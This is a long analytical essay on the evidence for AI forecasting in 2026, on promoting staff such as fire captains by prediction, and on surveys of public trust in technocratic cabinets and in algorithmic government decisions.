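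The paper's claims about accuracy are also the most likely to be out of date, since its evidence predates the AI systems of 2026. That evidence still bears on how often a complex model predicts much better than a simple one, a question left open by the case for authorising forecasts by rule. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that, across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand do about as well as machine learning. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, found the same and kept the simpler models because people could interpret them. Where that holds, legislators can enact a points formula instead of a model. Where no formula separates the candidates either, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, a random choice among everyone who meets a minimum standard. An institution can publish that rule in advance too.

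### AI forecasting in late 2026

The AI systems of 2026 are about as good as the best human forecasters at questions about public events. In the Metaculus Cup, a tournament the forecasting website Metaculus runs each season, people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning the summer cup at 15%. By 20 August a bot was in the lead and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete. AI systems finished the summer cup in first and second place, the first win for an AI, as AFP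 reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Rankings based on fifty questions depend a lot on luck. Only two of the ten best human forecasters of the spring cup were in the top ten when Alexander checked midway through the summer. A separate Metaculus series gives steadier results because it matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on several hundred questions a season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

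Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. So the best AI systems can forecast, but not every system a town might buy can.

ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. The comparison extrapolates from forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024, and the institute warns that it grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes parity, reporting that AI has not matched superforecasters in Good Judgment's work for clients. However, Good Judgment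 sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and it acknowledges that its sample is small. The Metaculus results, which use fresh human forecasts each season, are strong evidence of parity.

It is not yet clear whether AI will become much better than people at prediction. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also co-wrote the case against predictive optimisation, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that much of geopolitics is down to chance and that people already forecast it nearly as well as possible. The results so far fit this prediction, but they would also fit if AI were on its way to overtaking people.

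### From public events to individual careers

A forecast can match those of the best human forecasters and still be inaccurate. Alexander points out that forecasters' scores depend on how hard the questions are, so tournaments can only rank forecasters against each other. If the best human judges could predict captains' performance with a validity of only 0.2, an AI that equalled them would also have a validity of 0.2.

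A forecaster of public events can also easily find news reports, polls and past statistics, and often a market price for the outcome. On some ForecastBench questions the forecasters see a prediction market's price, and *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had seen, with none demonstrably better. No prediction market covers the prospects of a town's firefighters, and the commission has a thin personnel file, much of it written by people with opinions about the candidate.

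Feedback on performance predictions is also slower, because a forecast of a captain's first three years takes three years to check. The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in spring 2026 all resolved between January and May, so developers could see within months what their systems got wrong.

Selection also requires conditional predictions. The commission needs to know what would happen *if* it appointed the fourth candidate, not who will become captain. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement, but in November 2026 they still thought AI was behind top superforecasters.

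A correct conditional forecast can still mislead. If voters tend to turn to one party when the economy is already bad, "the economy will be weak if that party wins" can be true even if the party does no harm. Similarly, a fire department that sends its strongest captains to its most dangerous station may find that strong captains lose more buildings. An institution needs a causal forecast, such as a comparison of how the same town would fare under two different captains, but nobody can observe both outcomes. The institute's researchers are trying to work around this problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. Wang and colleagues think that the need for causal knowledge affects nearly every decision about people, and they dispute Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that many policy problems need only a prediction.

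An AI model's general ability may not help it much in predicting individuals either. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) compared four large language models that were given detailed profiles of survey respondents with four conventional machine-learning models trained on the survey's own outcomes. The conventional models predicted individual respondents better on all three outcomes. They could do so because they had outcomes to learn from, and a small fire department has few of these.

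### Studies of jobs and leadership

Research on actual jobs is more encouraging than these doubts suggest, though it mostly concerns large employers. *Human Capital in Context* (2026), which models how long workers stay with an employer, cites a 2021 study of company boards by Isil Erel and colleagues. They used machine learning to predict how directors would perform, and choosing directors by algorithm improved on the firms' own choices. The firms had relied on judgement, however, so this comparison doesn't show whether an algorithm would also improve on an examination.

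190 Research Blog's *Improving AI Hiring* describes an experiment with microfinance loan officers by Marie-Pierre Dargnies, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Dorothea Kübler. They trained a model to predict officers' productivity but faced the usual shortage of employee records. They collected new information from applicants through behavioural measures, which improved the AI's hiring. Du, Xin and Wang (2026), in *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models*, automated the expert work of reading interview transcripts to identify the abilities a job needs. They report strong predictive validity at a software outsourcing company. One company is a narrow base for a general claim, and one of the three researchers works in the technology industry.

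AI can also improve the information behind a forecast, without making the forecast, by interviewing applicants. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, found that applicants interviewed by an AI agent were 12% more likely to get an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and they were no less productive. The AI's interviews were more consistent across applicants and drew out more job-relevant information. The firm found and kept more good applicants, but it did not get better work from each one, which is what a fire commission would be hoping for.

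In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), people led teams of AI agents and also teams of humans. According to AEI's *Measuring and Building Human Leadership in an AI World*, the 249 participants worked on "hidden profile" problems, in which each team member holds part of the information and the leader has to draw it out. The researchers moved leaders at random between human groups to separate each leader's effect from the quality of the team. Leaders' scores with AI agents had a correlation of 0.81 with their effect on human teams. If a forecast of captains' performance were as accurate, the top fifth of a large pool, chosen by forecast, would perform on average 1.13 standard deviations better than the pool as a whole.

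The design avoids two problems that distort most estimates of validity. Every participant led a team, so there was performance data on everyone, and the outcome was the leader's actual effect instead of a superior's opinion. But the test and the outcome were very similar exercises in the same laboratory. Leaders who asked more questions and let others take turns did better in both. It is far from clear that these habits would help a fire captain in a burning building, or that a score would still predict anything three years later.

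If the result did carry over, it would support the examination at least as much as the forecast, because Weidmann and colleagues built a test that candidates take themselves and can prepare for. An Illinois fire department that could show the test was related to the job might add it to the promotion list before the next competition, and would then get the better captain by appointing the first person on the list.

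## Public trust under technocratic cabinets

A commission that promotes the fourth candidate because of a forecast gives them power based on their expected results, although another person earned the post under the usual procedure. Democratic governments have often done something similar without AI, by appointing economists, judges or doctors who had never stood for election as ministers. Leaders who bypass the normal electoral route to office usually point to the results they expect from experts. Technocratic cabinets, which such experts lead or largely staff, are the nearest historical parallel to deferring to AI predictions, and researchers have measured how citizens responded to them.

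### Types of technocratic government

Vittori, Pilet and colleagues (2023), in *Technocratic Ministers in Office in European Countries (2000–2020)*, count ministers as technocrats only if they had never belonged to a party, had never run for office, and had studied or worked in the ministry's field. The last condition excludes some outsiders, such as Letizia Moratti, a business executive with a degree in political science who became Italy's education minister in 2001.

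Political scientists distinguish governments by how many posts technocrats hold and how broad the government's mandate is, so a single technocrat does not make a cabinet technocratic.

| Type | Who holds the posts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Party cabinet with some technocrats | Mostly party politicians, under a party prime minister | Spain under Pedro Sánchez, 2020 |
| Technocrat-led cabinet | A technocrat as prime minister, with ministers of both kinds | Italy under Mario Draghi, 2021–2022, with 7 technocrats and 15 party ministers |
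| Fully technocratic cabinet | Technocrats only, or almost only | Italy under Mario Monti, 2011–2013 |
| Caretaker cabinet | Often technocrats, with a mandate limited to a few matters | Austria under Brigitte Bierlein, 2019–2020 |

Vittori and colleagues' data cover 7,035 ministerial appointments in 31 European countries. Technocrats received 845, or about 12%, and their share rose from 9.5% in the 2000s to 14.2% in the 2010s. They held more than a quarter of the posts in Cyprus, Bulgaria and Hungary. Only 21 of about 300 governments had a technocrat as prime minister, so most technocrats served under party politicians. About a third of the technocrats had been senior civil servants, 19% academics and 15% business executives.

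In *Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe*, Pilet, Puleo and Vittori (2023) extended the data to 2022, which brought the total to more than 7,000 ministers and about 900 technocrats. They looked for what predicts the share of technocrats in cabinets that parties formed. Neither economic growth nor unemployment in the previous year had a significant effect. The best predictor was the strength of populist parties in the government. Other things being equal, the share of technocrats was about 27 percentage points higher in cabinets that only populists supported than in cabinets without populist support.

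The researchers cannot tell why populist parties appoint technocrats. These parties may lack experienced people of their own or want to look reliable to allies and lenders. Parties of any kind can also use a technocrat as a scapegoat for unpopular policies. These possible motives weaken the parallel with a fire commission, which would follow a forecast because it believed the forecast. Leaders who appoint an expert to reassure investors or take the blame may have no view about whether the expert will govern better.

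### Monti's appointment

Mario Monti became Italy's prime minister in November 2011, when the country's borrowing costs were unsustainable and Silvio Berlusconi had just resigned. Monti was an economist and former European commissioner who had never held elected office, and he appointed only technocrats to his cabinet.

In *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy*, Merler (2019) treated Monti's appointment as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control sorts people into comparable groups roughly at random. Merler measured satisfaction with democracy. Theory could not predict whether it would rise or fall, because a technocratic government reduces citizens' participation but may solve problems more effectively. According to the summary in *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?* (Vittori, Paulis and colleagues, 2022), Monti's appointment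 coincided with a rise in satisfaction with democracy and more positive expectations for the economy.

This counts against the idea that people automatically resent unelected rulers. It is weaker evidence that Italians welcomed technocracy, because Berlusconi left as Monti arrived. An analysis on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, found that Italians became more confident about the economy after Berlusconi resigned. If relief at his departure produced most of the improvement, a party politician might have been welcomed just as much. Monti's appointment is also a single case, from a time when many Italians feared national bankruptcy.

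### The election that followed

Monti was no longer popular by the next election. Culpepper (2014), in *The Political Economy of Unmediated Democracy*, explains why by comparing him with the Italian technocrats of the 1990s. Those governments negotiated their pension and wage reforms with the trade unions, which identified obstacles and helped win consent. Monti's government consulted unions, employers and parties very little, and justified its programme by the need to restore Italy's ability to borrow.

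Culpepper uses "unmediated democracy" to describe government that neither parties nor large social groups actively support, although parties in parliament keep it in office. This arrangement let Monti's cabinet cut the budget quickly, but liberalisation and institutional reform stalled because they needed allies. In Culpepper's account, the cabinet was popular only because the public saw no alternative, and that kind of support lasts until the crisis eases.

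Monti's government fell when the main centre-right party withdrew its support. In the February 2013 election, the centrists who ran with him won just over 10% of the vote. The centre-left and centre-right coalitions won about 30% each, and the Five Star Movement, a populist party led by the comedian Beppe Grillo, won 25% after campaigning against Monti's record.

Culpepper's account is an interpretation of one case, so it cannot show that technocracy drove voters to the populists. Five Star also campaigned against the established parties of left and right. The government's policies were painful, and Culpepper expects austerity to defeat any government of this kind at the polls. Ireland, Portugal and Spain made their cuts under party governments, but those countries differ from Italy in too many ways to show how Italians would have voted if elected ministers had made the same cuts. Populism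 may also lead to technocracy, since populists in power appoint more technocrats. The 2013 vote does show that the public can welcome an expert government warmly and its leader can still do poorly in an election fifteen months later.

A similar problem affects comparisons between countries. Pastorella, in *Exploring the Impact of the Technocratic Experience on Citizens' Political Trust*, used Eurobarometer surveys, the EU's regular opinion polls, to test how the technocratic governments appointed since the financial crisis affected trust and satisfaction with democracy. Pastorella argues that technocratic government is more a symptom than a cause of the declining quality of European democracy. If so, some of the distrust surrounding such a cabinet predated it and helped bring it to power.

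### Perceived and actual results

Trust in institutions fell across most of Europe between 2008 and 2014, most severely in the south. In those years the EU and the International Monetary Fund demanded reforms from several countries in return for loans. Voters therefore lost control over policy just as many were getting poorer, and either change could explain the fall in trust.

The political scientist Daniel Devine tried to separate the effects of the economy from those of outside intervention, using the 2009 and 2014 European Election Studies surveys and a case study of Portugal in 2012. People's perception of the economy mattered most for their satisfaction with democracy and trust in parliament, while its actual performance was not a significant predictor. Devine found no evidence that people trusted their institutions less if they thought that the EU or the IMF was responsible for economic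 policy. In the countries that the crisis hit hardest and that received such interventions, those people were more satisfied and more trusting.

Devine studied bailouts, and most of the countries kept party governments, so the result applies to technocratic cabinets only by analogy. The study also cannot fully settle whether views of the economy shape trust or the reverse, since people who already trust a government may judge its economy more favorably. Still, it supports the view that results matter more than procedure, as long as people notice the results. But residents mostly cannot see the gain from a better captain.

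One plausible reading of the finding about responsibility is that people forgave their own parliament because they could blame somebody else. If so, a commission that blamed its model for a bad choice of captain might keep the public's trust without anyone answering for the decision.

### Whether an expert's name wins support

Experiments avoid the problem that Berlusconi's resignation caused, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees. Vittori, Paulis and colleagues surveyed 5,003 Italians while Draghi's mixed cabinet was in office. Each respondent rated five policy proposals from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly attributed each proposal to either a technocratic minister or the leader of a party in Draghi's coalition.

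| Proposal | Technocratic minister | Party leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Less bureaucracy and better online public services | 8.0 | 6.9 to 7.5 |
| Lower taxes for the self-employed | 6.6 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Higher taxes on the richest 7% | 6.8 | 6.3 to 6.4 |
| Tighter entry rules for asylum seekers | 6.1 | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Easier citizenship for immigrants born in Italy | 6.0 | 5.7 to 5.8 |

Attaching a technocrat's name to a proposal added half a point across all five. The gain was somewhat larger for economic proposals than for cultural ones, and also for online services, a goal that left and right share, but the evidence for these differences is weak.

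The effect was strongest among people who disliked the policy, and hearing that an expert had made a proposal did not raise support among people who already agreed with it. For each step to the right on the scale where respondents placed themselves politically, support for a right-wing proposal rose by 0.39 points when a party leader made it and by 0.16 when a technocrat did. Support for a left-wing proposal fell by 0.34 points per step under a party leader and by 0.20 under a technocrat. Attributing a proposal to a technocrat therefore roughly halved the influence of ideology on support.

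This is the best evidence for the argument from results, since an institution most needs legitimacy among those who lose. But the party figures and technocrats in the experiment differed in more than expertise. The party figures were leaders, while the technocrats were serving ministers with known careers, such as Marta Cartabia, a former constitutional judge, so respondents may have been reacting to the office or to the individual. They were also judging proposals that parliament would still have to pass.

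### Expertise or independence

Unlike ordinary politicians, technocrats know the subject and don't belong to a party. If people approve of technocrats more out of dislike for parties than respect for competence, that approval would offer little support for following an accurate forecast.

Marlier, Kaltenegger and Ennser-Jedenastik (2024), in *Why do people like technocrats?*, separated the effects of party independence and expertise. In October 2022 they showed 3,072 Austrians short descriptions of a new economics minister and a new education minister. They randomly varied whether each minister was a long-standing member of the conservative People's Party or had no party. They also randomly varied whether the minister had been an office clerk or had relevant experience, as managing director of a retail company for the economics minister or head of a secondary school for the education minister.

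Relevant experience raised the minister's perceived knowledge of the subject by 1.4 to 2.7 points on an 11-point scale. Party membership lowered it by 0.2 to 0.4 points, whatever the minister's experience, and also reduced the credit respondents gave for experience. The penalty disappeared among people likely to vote for the People's Party. Expertise therefore mattered much more than independence, and the objection to party members came mostly from people who disliked that party.

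Respondents also expected an independent minister to win less support for reforms from the governing parties and the Austrian states than a party minister would, by 0.26 points for economics and 0.41 for education. They seem to have anticipated Monti's difficulty, that an expert outsider can know what to do but lack the allies to do it.

A larger survey, reported in *Technocracy above partisanship?* (Vittori, Rojon and colleagues, 2023), held expertise constant. More than 20,000 people in 14 European countries were asked to imagine a party choosing a health minister from two candidates. Both were 45-year-old doctors who had worked in paediatrics, but one had also sat in parliament for the party since 2010. When the respondent's favourite party made the choice, the non-partisan doctor scored about 0.4 points higher out of 10, although the researchers had expected people to prefer their own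 party's politician. When the least-liked party made the choice, the gap was 1.1 points.

The party made an even bigger difference. The politician scored about 6.5 as the candidate of respondents' favourite party, while the non-partisan doctor scored 5.6 as the candidate of the party they liked least. An expert's independence did not make up for distrust of whoever appointed them. The survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a doctor in the health ministry was unusually appealing, so the gaps might be smaller for a transport minister.

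### Ministers who follow their own judgement

None of these results shows how much weight people want an expert's judgement to have against that of elected representatives. *The Lure of Technocrats* (Panel, Paulis and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment that tested this in July 2021 with about 9,700 people in France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Each respondent chose a prime minister and four other ministers, each time from two invented profiles whose features varied at random. These features were career, field of expertise, party membership, policy aims, age, gender, family background, and whether the minister would follow parliament's majority, public opinion or their own expertise.

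In Panel and colleagues' experiment, expertise raised a candidate's chance of selection by about 4 percentage points on average. An earlier Spanish experiment by Sebastián Lavezzolo and colleagues found an effect of about 30 points, but it described candidates as either renowned experts or people with no experience in economics. Panel and colleagues gave every candidate a PhD and compared, for example, a professor of agronomy with a professor of public law as minister of agriculture. The apparent demand for expertise therefore depends heavily on how sharply the candidates differ in a study. For the four specialised ministers, respondents' choices depended most on whether they shared the candidate's policy aims.

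Respondents in all six countries tended to penalise ministers who would follow the parliamentary majority instead of their own expertise. The penalty was 5 points or less in France, Germany and the UK, but more than 15 for a prime minister in Italy and Poland. In France, Germany and the UK, however, a minister who would follow public opinion was more popular than one who would rely on expertise. Respondents there wanted ministers to be more independent of parliament but still guided by the public, which is different from supporting rule by experts.

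Party membership hurt candidates in France, Italy, Poland and Spain but not in Germany or the UK. Preferences were much the same for a prime minister as for a minister of agriculture, which is surprising if people want experts only in technical posts. Panel and colleagues cite two studies that found a narrower demand for experts. In an experiment by Eri Bertsou, also in six European countries, support for independent experts was strongest when they designed or implemented policies and weaker when they made the final decision. In a Spanish study, most voters wanted experts to have a bigger role but not to replace elected governments. For a fire commission, the equivalent would be using the forecast as advice.

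### Who wants experts in charge

Support for having experts make decisions instead of the government is very high in some countries when survey questions refer to experts in general. In World Values Survey results collected by Vittori, Rojon and colleagues, approval ranged from 23% in Greece to 89% in Albania, with Germany at 56%. Panel and colleagues warn that such questions may overstate demand because "experts" is an abstract and flattering word.

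One of two rival accounts describes supporters of technocracy as alienated people who have given up on democracy. *Technocratic attitudes* (2016), by Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella, partly supports this. It found that preferences for expert decisions depended on people's beliefs about the merits of democracy and their trust in representative institutions, and that a country's past experience of authoritarian party rule explained much of the variation between countries.

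The other portrait comes from Bertsou and Caramani's survey of nine European countries. *Who wants technocrats?* (Chiru and Enyedi, 2021) summarises its finding that supporters of technocracy were better educated and more urban than supporters of either populism or party democracy. They took more interest in politics than populists did and trusted institutions more, though less than people who favoured party democracy.

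Chiru and Enyedi's own study suggests that both portraits are partly right. They surveyed 10,719 people in nine countries in Europe and Latin America in 2017. The strongest predictors of support for replacing politicians with experts were authoritarian values and low political efficacy, the feeling that one's opinions and actions make no difference in politics. Seeing corruption as a major problem was a weaker predictor. Civic activism was also associated with support for experts, as, in part, was satisfaction with democracy. Many supporters were active citizens who thought that parties governed badly. The sample had too many young people and too few with little schooling, which matters for claims about who is alienated.

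Low political efficacy, the belief that one has little influence over politics, makes it harder to infer from people's approval of experts that they also approve of the procedure that appointed them. People who think voting changes nothing think they lose little by preferring an expert. Their approval may mean only that they see no procedure worth defending, and it might fall if a reform gave them more influence.

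Researchers also disagree about whether experience makes people accept technocrats. Chiru and Enyedi found more support in countries that had already had technocratic cabinets. Bertsou and Pastorella found no effect of past technocratic governments, and Panel and colleagues concluded that experience with technocratic ministers did not explain the differences between the six countries they studied. These studies therefore provide no firm support for the idea, drawn from Weber's discussion of succession, that people come to accept an unusual method of selection once it is familiar. Greece, which had a technocratic prime minister in 2011 and 2012, was the least enthusiastic country in the World Values Survey figures.

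### How close the parallel is

These governments took office under the rules. According to *Italian Government*, a textbook case study, Monti's cabinet comfortably won motions of confidence in both chambers of parliament, with only the Northern League voting against. Draghi took office because Italy's president, Sergio Mattarella, asked him to form a government of national unity. The Conversation reported that Mattarella thought an election too risky during the pandemic. Voters could reasonably complain that they had less say than in an election, but the officials who made these choices had the power to make them.

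Parliamentary rules also leave far more discretion than a promotion list does. Voters elect a parliament, which decides which government to support. No rule entitled a particular politician to Monti's post, whereas Illinois law entitles the first candidate on the list to promotion. Overriding the list would be closer to a president keeping Monti in office after parliament had voted against him, and none of the surveys measured how people would react to that. The technocratic cabinets therefore support the view that rules can authorise a choice based on expected performance without an immediate loss of trust, but they provide almost no evidence that officials could break the rules for the same purpose and keep that trust.

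The cabinets were also temporary. In Vittori, Pilet and colleagues' data, half of the technocratic ministers had left within about 12 months, compared with 17 months for party ministers, and the difference came mostly from technocratic and technocrat-led governments. People may accept an exceptional government in a crisis that they would not accept as a normal arrangement. The Monti government stayed popular for little more than a year, but a commission that followed a forecast for every promotion would need lasting acceptance.

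Finally, technocratic ministers were people with public careers. Members of parliament could question them, parties could bring them down by withdrawing support, and in 2013 voters could judge Monti directly. Respondents in the 14-country survey could read about a doctor's training and decide whether it was good preparation for running a health ministry. A captain chosen by forecast can also answer questions, and a town can remove one who does badly. But the judgement behind the appointment came from a model, which has no career for residents to assess, and the council cannot call it in to defend its ranking.

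## How the public judges decisions made by algorithms

People might trust a government that relies on a model if it gets the work done well. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this on 1,198 people in the UK. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Participants came from an online panel and resembled the UK population in sex, age and politics, but were not a random sample.

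### Efficiency, trust and control

Each participant read descriptions of how the government handles tax returns, welfare applications, and the risk assessments behind bail decisions. For each task, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions of the description. The table gives the tax versions and the average results across all three tasks, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Version | What the tax description said | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
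|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Officials check returns by hand, slowly and with some mistakes | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | AI checks each return in seconds, refunds arrive faster and costs fall | 3.71 | About 4.5 |
| The same, plus dependency | The office has laid off its auditors, and those who remain cannot find the cause of the AI's errors | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |
| The same, plus no way to contest | Officials sign what the AI proposes without checking it, and the AI also handles the first round of objections | Below 3.21 | 5.36 |
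| The same, plus secrecy | The manufacturer will not reveal the AI's criteria, and the AI gives no reasons | Below 3.21 | 5.43 |

Reading about the efficient AI raised trust by half a point, about a third of a standard deviation, but it also made people agree more with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". When the description added one of the three problems, the sense of lost control rose by well over a point and trust fell below its level under human officials, even though these participants had also read about the faster refunds. About two thirds or more of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

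Wuttke and colleagues had expected this from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal hands a task to an agent whose work the principal cannot fully observe. A more capable agent does the task better but is harder to check, overrule or replace. They call the resulting danger for governments "failure by success". For example, a tax office adopts AI because it is fast, then lays off auditors because the AI is doing their work. When the AI starts making a systematic mistake, nobody is left who can find the cause, and the public that welcomed the faster refunds ends up trusting the government less. A fire commission that stopped interviewing candidates because its forecasts were good could likewise lose the ability to find the cause of its mistakes, and then the public's trust.

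The experiment supports the parts of this story better than their order. The researchers compared the answers of people who had read different descriptions in a single sitting, so they did not observe anyone's trust rise and then fall. The descriptions also presented problems as having already happened, not just as risks, and used loaded terms such as "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". No version described a human office with the same faults, where officials refused to give reasons or ignored objections, so part of the reaction may be to unaccountable government of any kind.

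The gain in trust is also hard to extend to promotions. Participants mostly valued the speed and lower cost described to them. Taxpayers notice these when a refund arrives early, but residents mostly cannot see the gain from a better captain.

### Decisions by politicians, by AI and by both

Trust in government and a feeling of control are only rough measures of legitimacy. Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, measured input, throughput and output legitimacy separately. In April 2019 they surveyed 572 volunteers from a German research panel about how the EU sets its annual budget. Some participants read about the real procedure, in which the European Commission drafts a budget and the member states and the European Parliament negotiate over it. Others read that an AI calculates the best distribution and the politicians then negotiate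 over it. The rest read that the AI calculates the distribution, auditors check the model, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign the budget.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Politicians decide | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: people like me can influence the decision | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| Throughput: the process is fair, satisfactory and appropriate | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 |
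| Output: the process can achieve its goals | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 |
| Output: I accept the decision and agree with it | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 |

The AI acting alone did worse than the politicians on all four measures. When politicians kept the final decision, the only clear loss was in input legitimacy, which was already very low. The researchers had predicted that people would expect better results from the AI than from the politicians, but people expected worse. This weakens the argument that better results will win public support, because participants had just read that the AI's distribution was optimal and still did not expect better results from it.

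The description didn't specify what the distribution was optimal for. A budget determines which goals a society will pay for, so on the view that AI may choose means but not set goals, AI should not make this decision. People might object less to an AI that picked a fire captain. The panel was also unusual in that nearly 60% of participants had been through higher education.

The formal signature did little to make participants see politicians as involved in the fully automated version. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated politicians' role at 2.63, compared with 3.41 when politicians negotiated over the AI's proposal and 4.45 under the real procedure. The fire commission appoints the captain and can override the forecast, so the decision is formally a joint one. But if commissioners sign whatever the forecast recommends, residents may well see it as the AI's decision and judge it accordingly.

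Lünich and Starke returned to the question with Roth in *With AI through the energy crisis* (2026), which asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines, a decision that German politicians were struggling with. They ran the survey in the summer of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In one version, an AI proposed sites using technical data and information about local acceptance. In the other, a council of citizens proposed them. A regional authority made the final decision in both.

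The result was much the same as for the EU budget. Input legitimacy was 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale with the AI, and the researchers detected no difference in throughput or output legitimacy. But the comparison was with a citizens' council, which gives people far more say than German planning usually does, so the gap might shrink or vanish in a comparison with ordinary officials. The study did not test an AI deciding alone.

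Monti took office in an emergency, so it matters whether a sense of emergency also makes people more willing to accept AI. Half of the participants read a statement by the economics minister, Robert Habeck, that energy is a weapon and that Germany needed renewable energy to be secure. The statement made no detectable difference to how legitimate participants found either procedure. This is weak evidence against an effect, because energy security was in the news all summer and participants who hadn't read the statement already thought national security played some part in the decision.

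People's attitudes to wind power mattered much more to their acceptance of the decision than who had chosen the sites. An attitude to wind power one standard deviation more favourable was associated with acceptance 0.63 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.17 for an equivalent difference in trust in AI. So respondents may rate a procedure highly partly because they like its outcome.

Lünich and colleagues cite studies in which people thought algorithmic decisions fairer than human ones, studies in which they thought them less fair, and studies that found no difference. Alex Ingrams and colleagues found that people thought an AI more competent than officials of the American tax service, but thought the officials' decisions more sincere and benevolent. A firefighter could similarly believe the forecast and still feel wronged by it.

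### Helping legislators and replacing them

Survey respondents also distinguish between AI that helps and AI that decides, but they judge both more harshly. *Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analysed answers collected in November 2024 from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated two uses of AI from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

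| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five British respondents gave the lowest possible rating to AI that makes decisions, and almost half gave it to AI that only helps with them. In Japan, the ratings for the two uses were only 0.27 points apart, so the gap depends a good deal on the country.

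AI looks worse in the British answers than in the German experiments, in which a mixed procedure did nearly as well as politicians. But the German researchers had separate groups rate human and mixed procedures on the same scale, and neither did very well, while Pickering and colleagues asked only about AI. A low rating for AI does not mean that people are content with legislators who work without it. British respondents rated their trust in government at an average of just 2.85 out of 7.

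In the UK, people who trusted government more were more supportive of AI that helps legislators, with each extra point of trust associated with 0.10 points more support. Trust had no clear association with support for AI that replaces legislators. In Japan, trust went with more support for both uses. UK university graduates were more favourable than others to AI that assists legislators but not to AI that makes decisions in legislators' place, so they seem to distinguish between the two uses rather than favour technology in general. These are correlations, and all the respondents' measured characteristics and attitudes together explained at most 27% of the variation in their answers.

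In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2022) used a survey in which 1,115 Germans rated six uses of AI. These ranged from routine administrative tasks, to informing ministries and assisting members of parliament, to making politicians' decisions and standing for election. Support fell as the AI's authority grew. Only routine administration scored above the middle of the scale, and roughly one in ten respondents gave a middling score or better to AI taking the place of politicians.

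König also asked what kind of democracy people wanted. As König expected, people who cared most about competing views and the chance to challenge decisions were less willing to see AI replace politicians. But people who wanted experts to run the country were not more willing. Supporters of replacement tended to think of politics as a way of giving people whatever they currently prefer, by whatever means work. The survey covers one country and shows only associations, but it is a good reason not to treat the popularity of technocratic ministers as evidence of public support for following a model.

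*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes a similar pattern in other fields. People tend to welcome AI that adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and to be wary of AI that seems to replace judgement or threaten civil liberties.

### Why some polls look more favourable

A well-known series of polls seems to contradict this. In 2021, IE University's *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots* reported that more than half of Europeans supported the idea. The Spanish university had surveyed people in 11 countries, including China and the United States.

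Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports that researchers asked 2,769 people how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. This question is narrower than the headline, and it combines two proposals. Someone who thinks parliament has too many members, or who is fed up with politicians, has a reason to say yes without caring about AI. König makes this criticism and advises treating the result with caution.

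The proposal also leaves people in parliament who could outvote the AI, so agreeing to it is a much smaller step than agreeing to let AI take politicians' decisions. The headline's "replace national MPs" omits "some".

The result didn't hold everywhere in Europe either. About 65% of Spaniards were in favour, but only about 45% of Germans and Dutch people were. In the UK, 69% were against, which is not far from what Pickering and colleagues found three years later. With about 250 people per country on average, a national figure could easily be off by six percentage points.

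Two years earlier, the same university asked a different question and got a very different answer. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) covered eight countries and found that 25% of respondents were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The change of wording is a simpler explanation for the gap than a doubling of support between 2019 and 2021, so the two figures are not good evidence of a trend.

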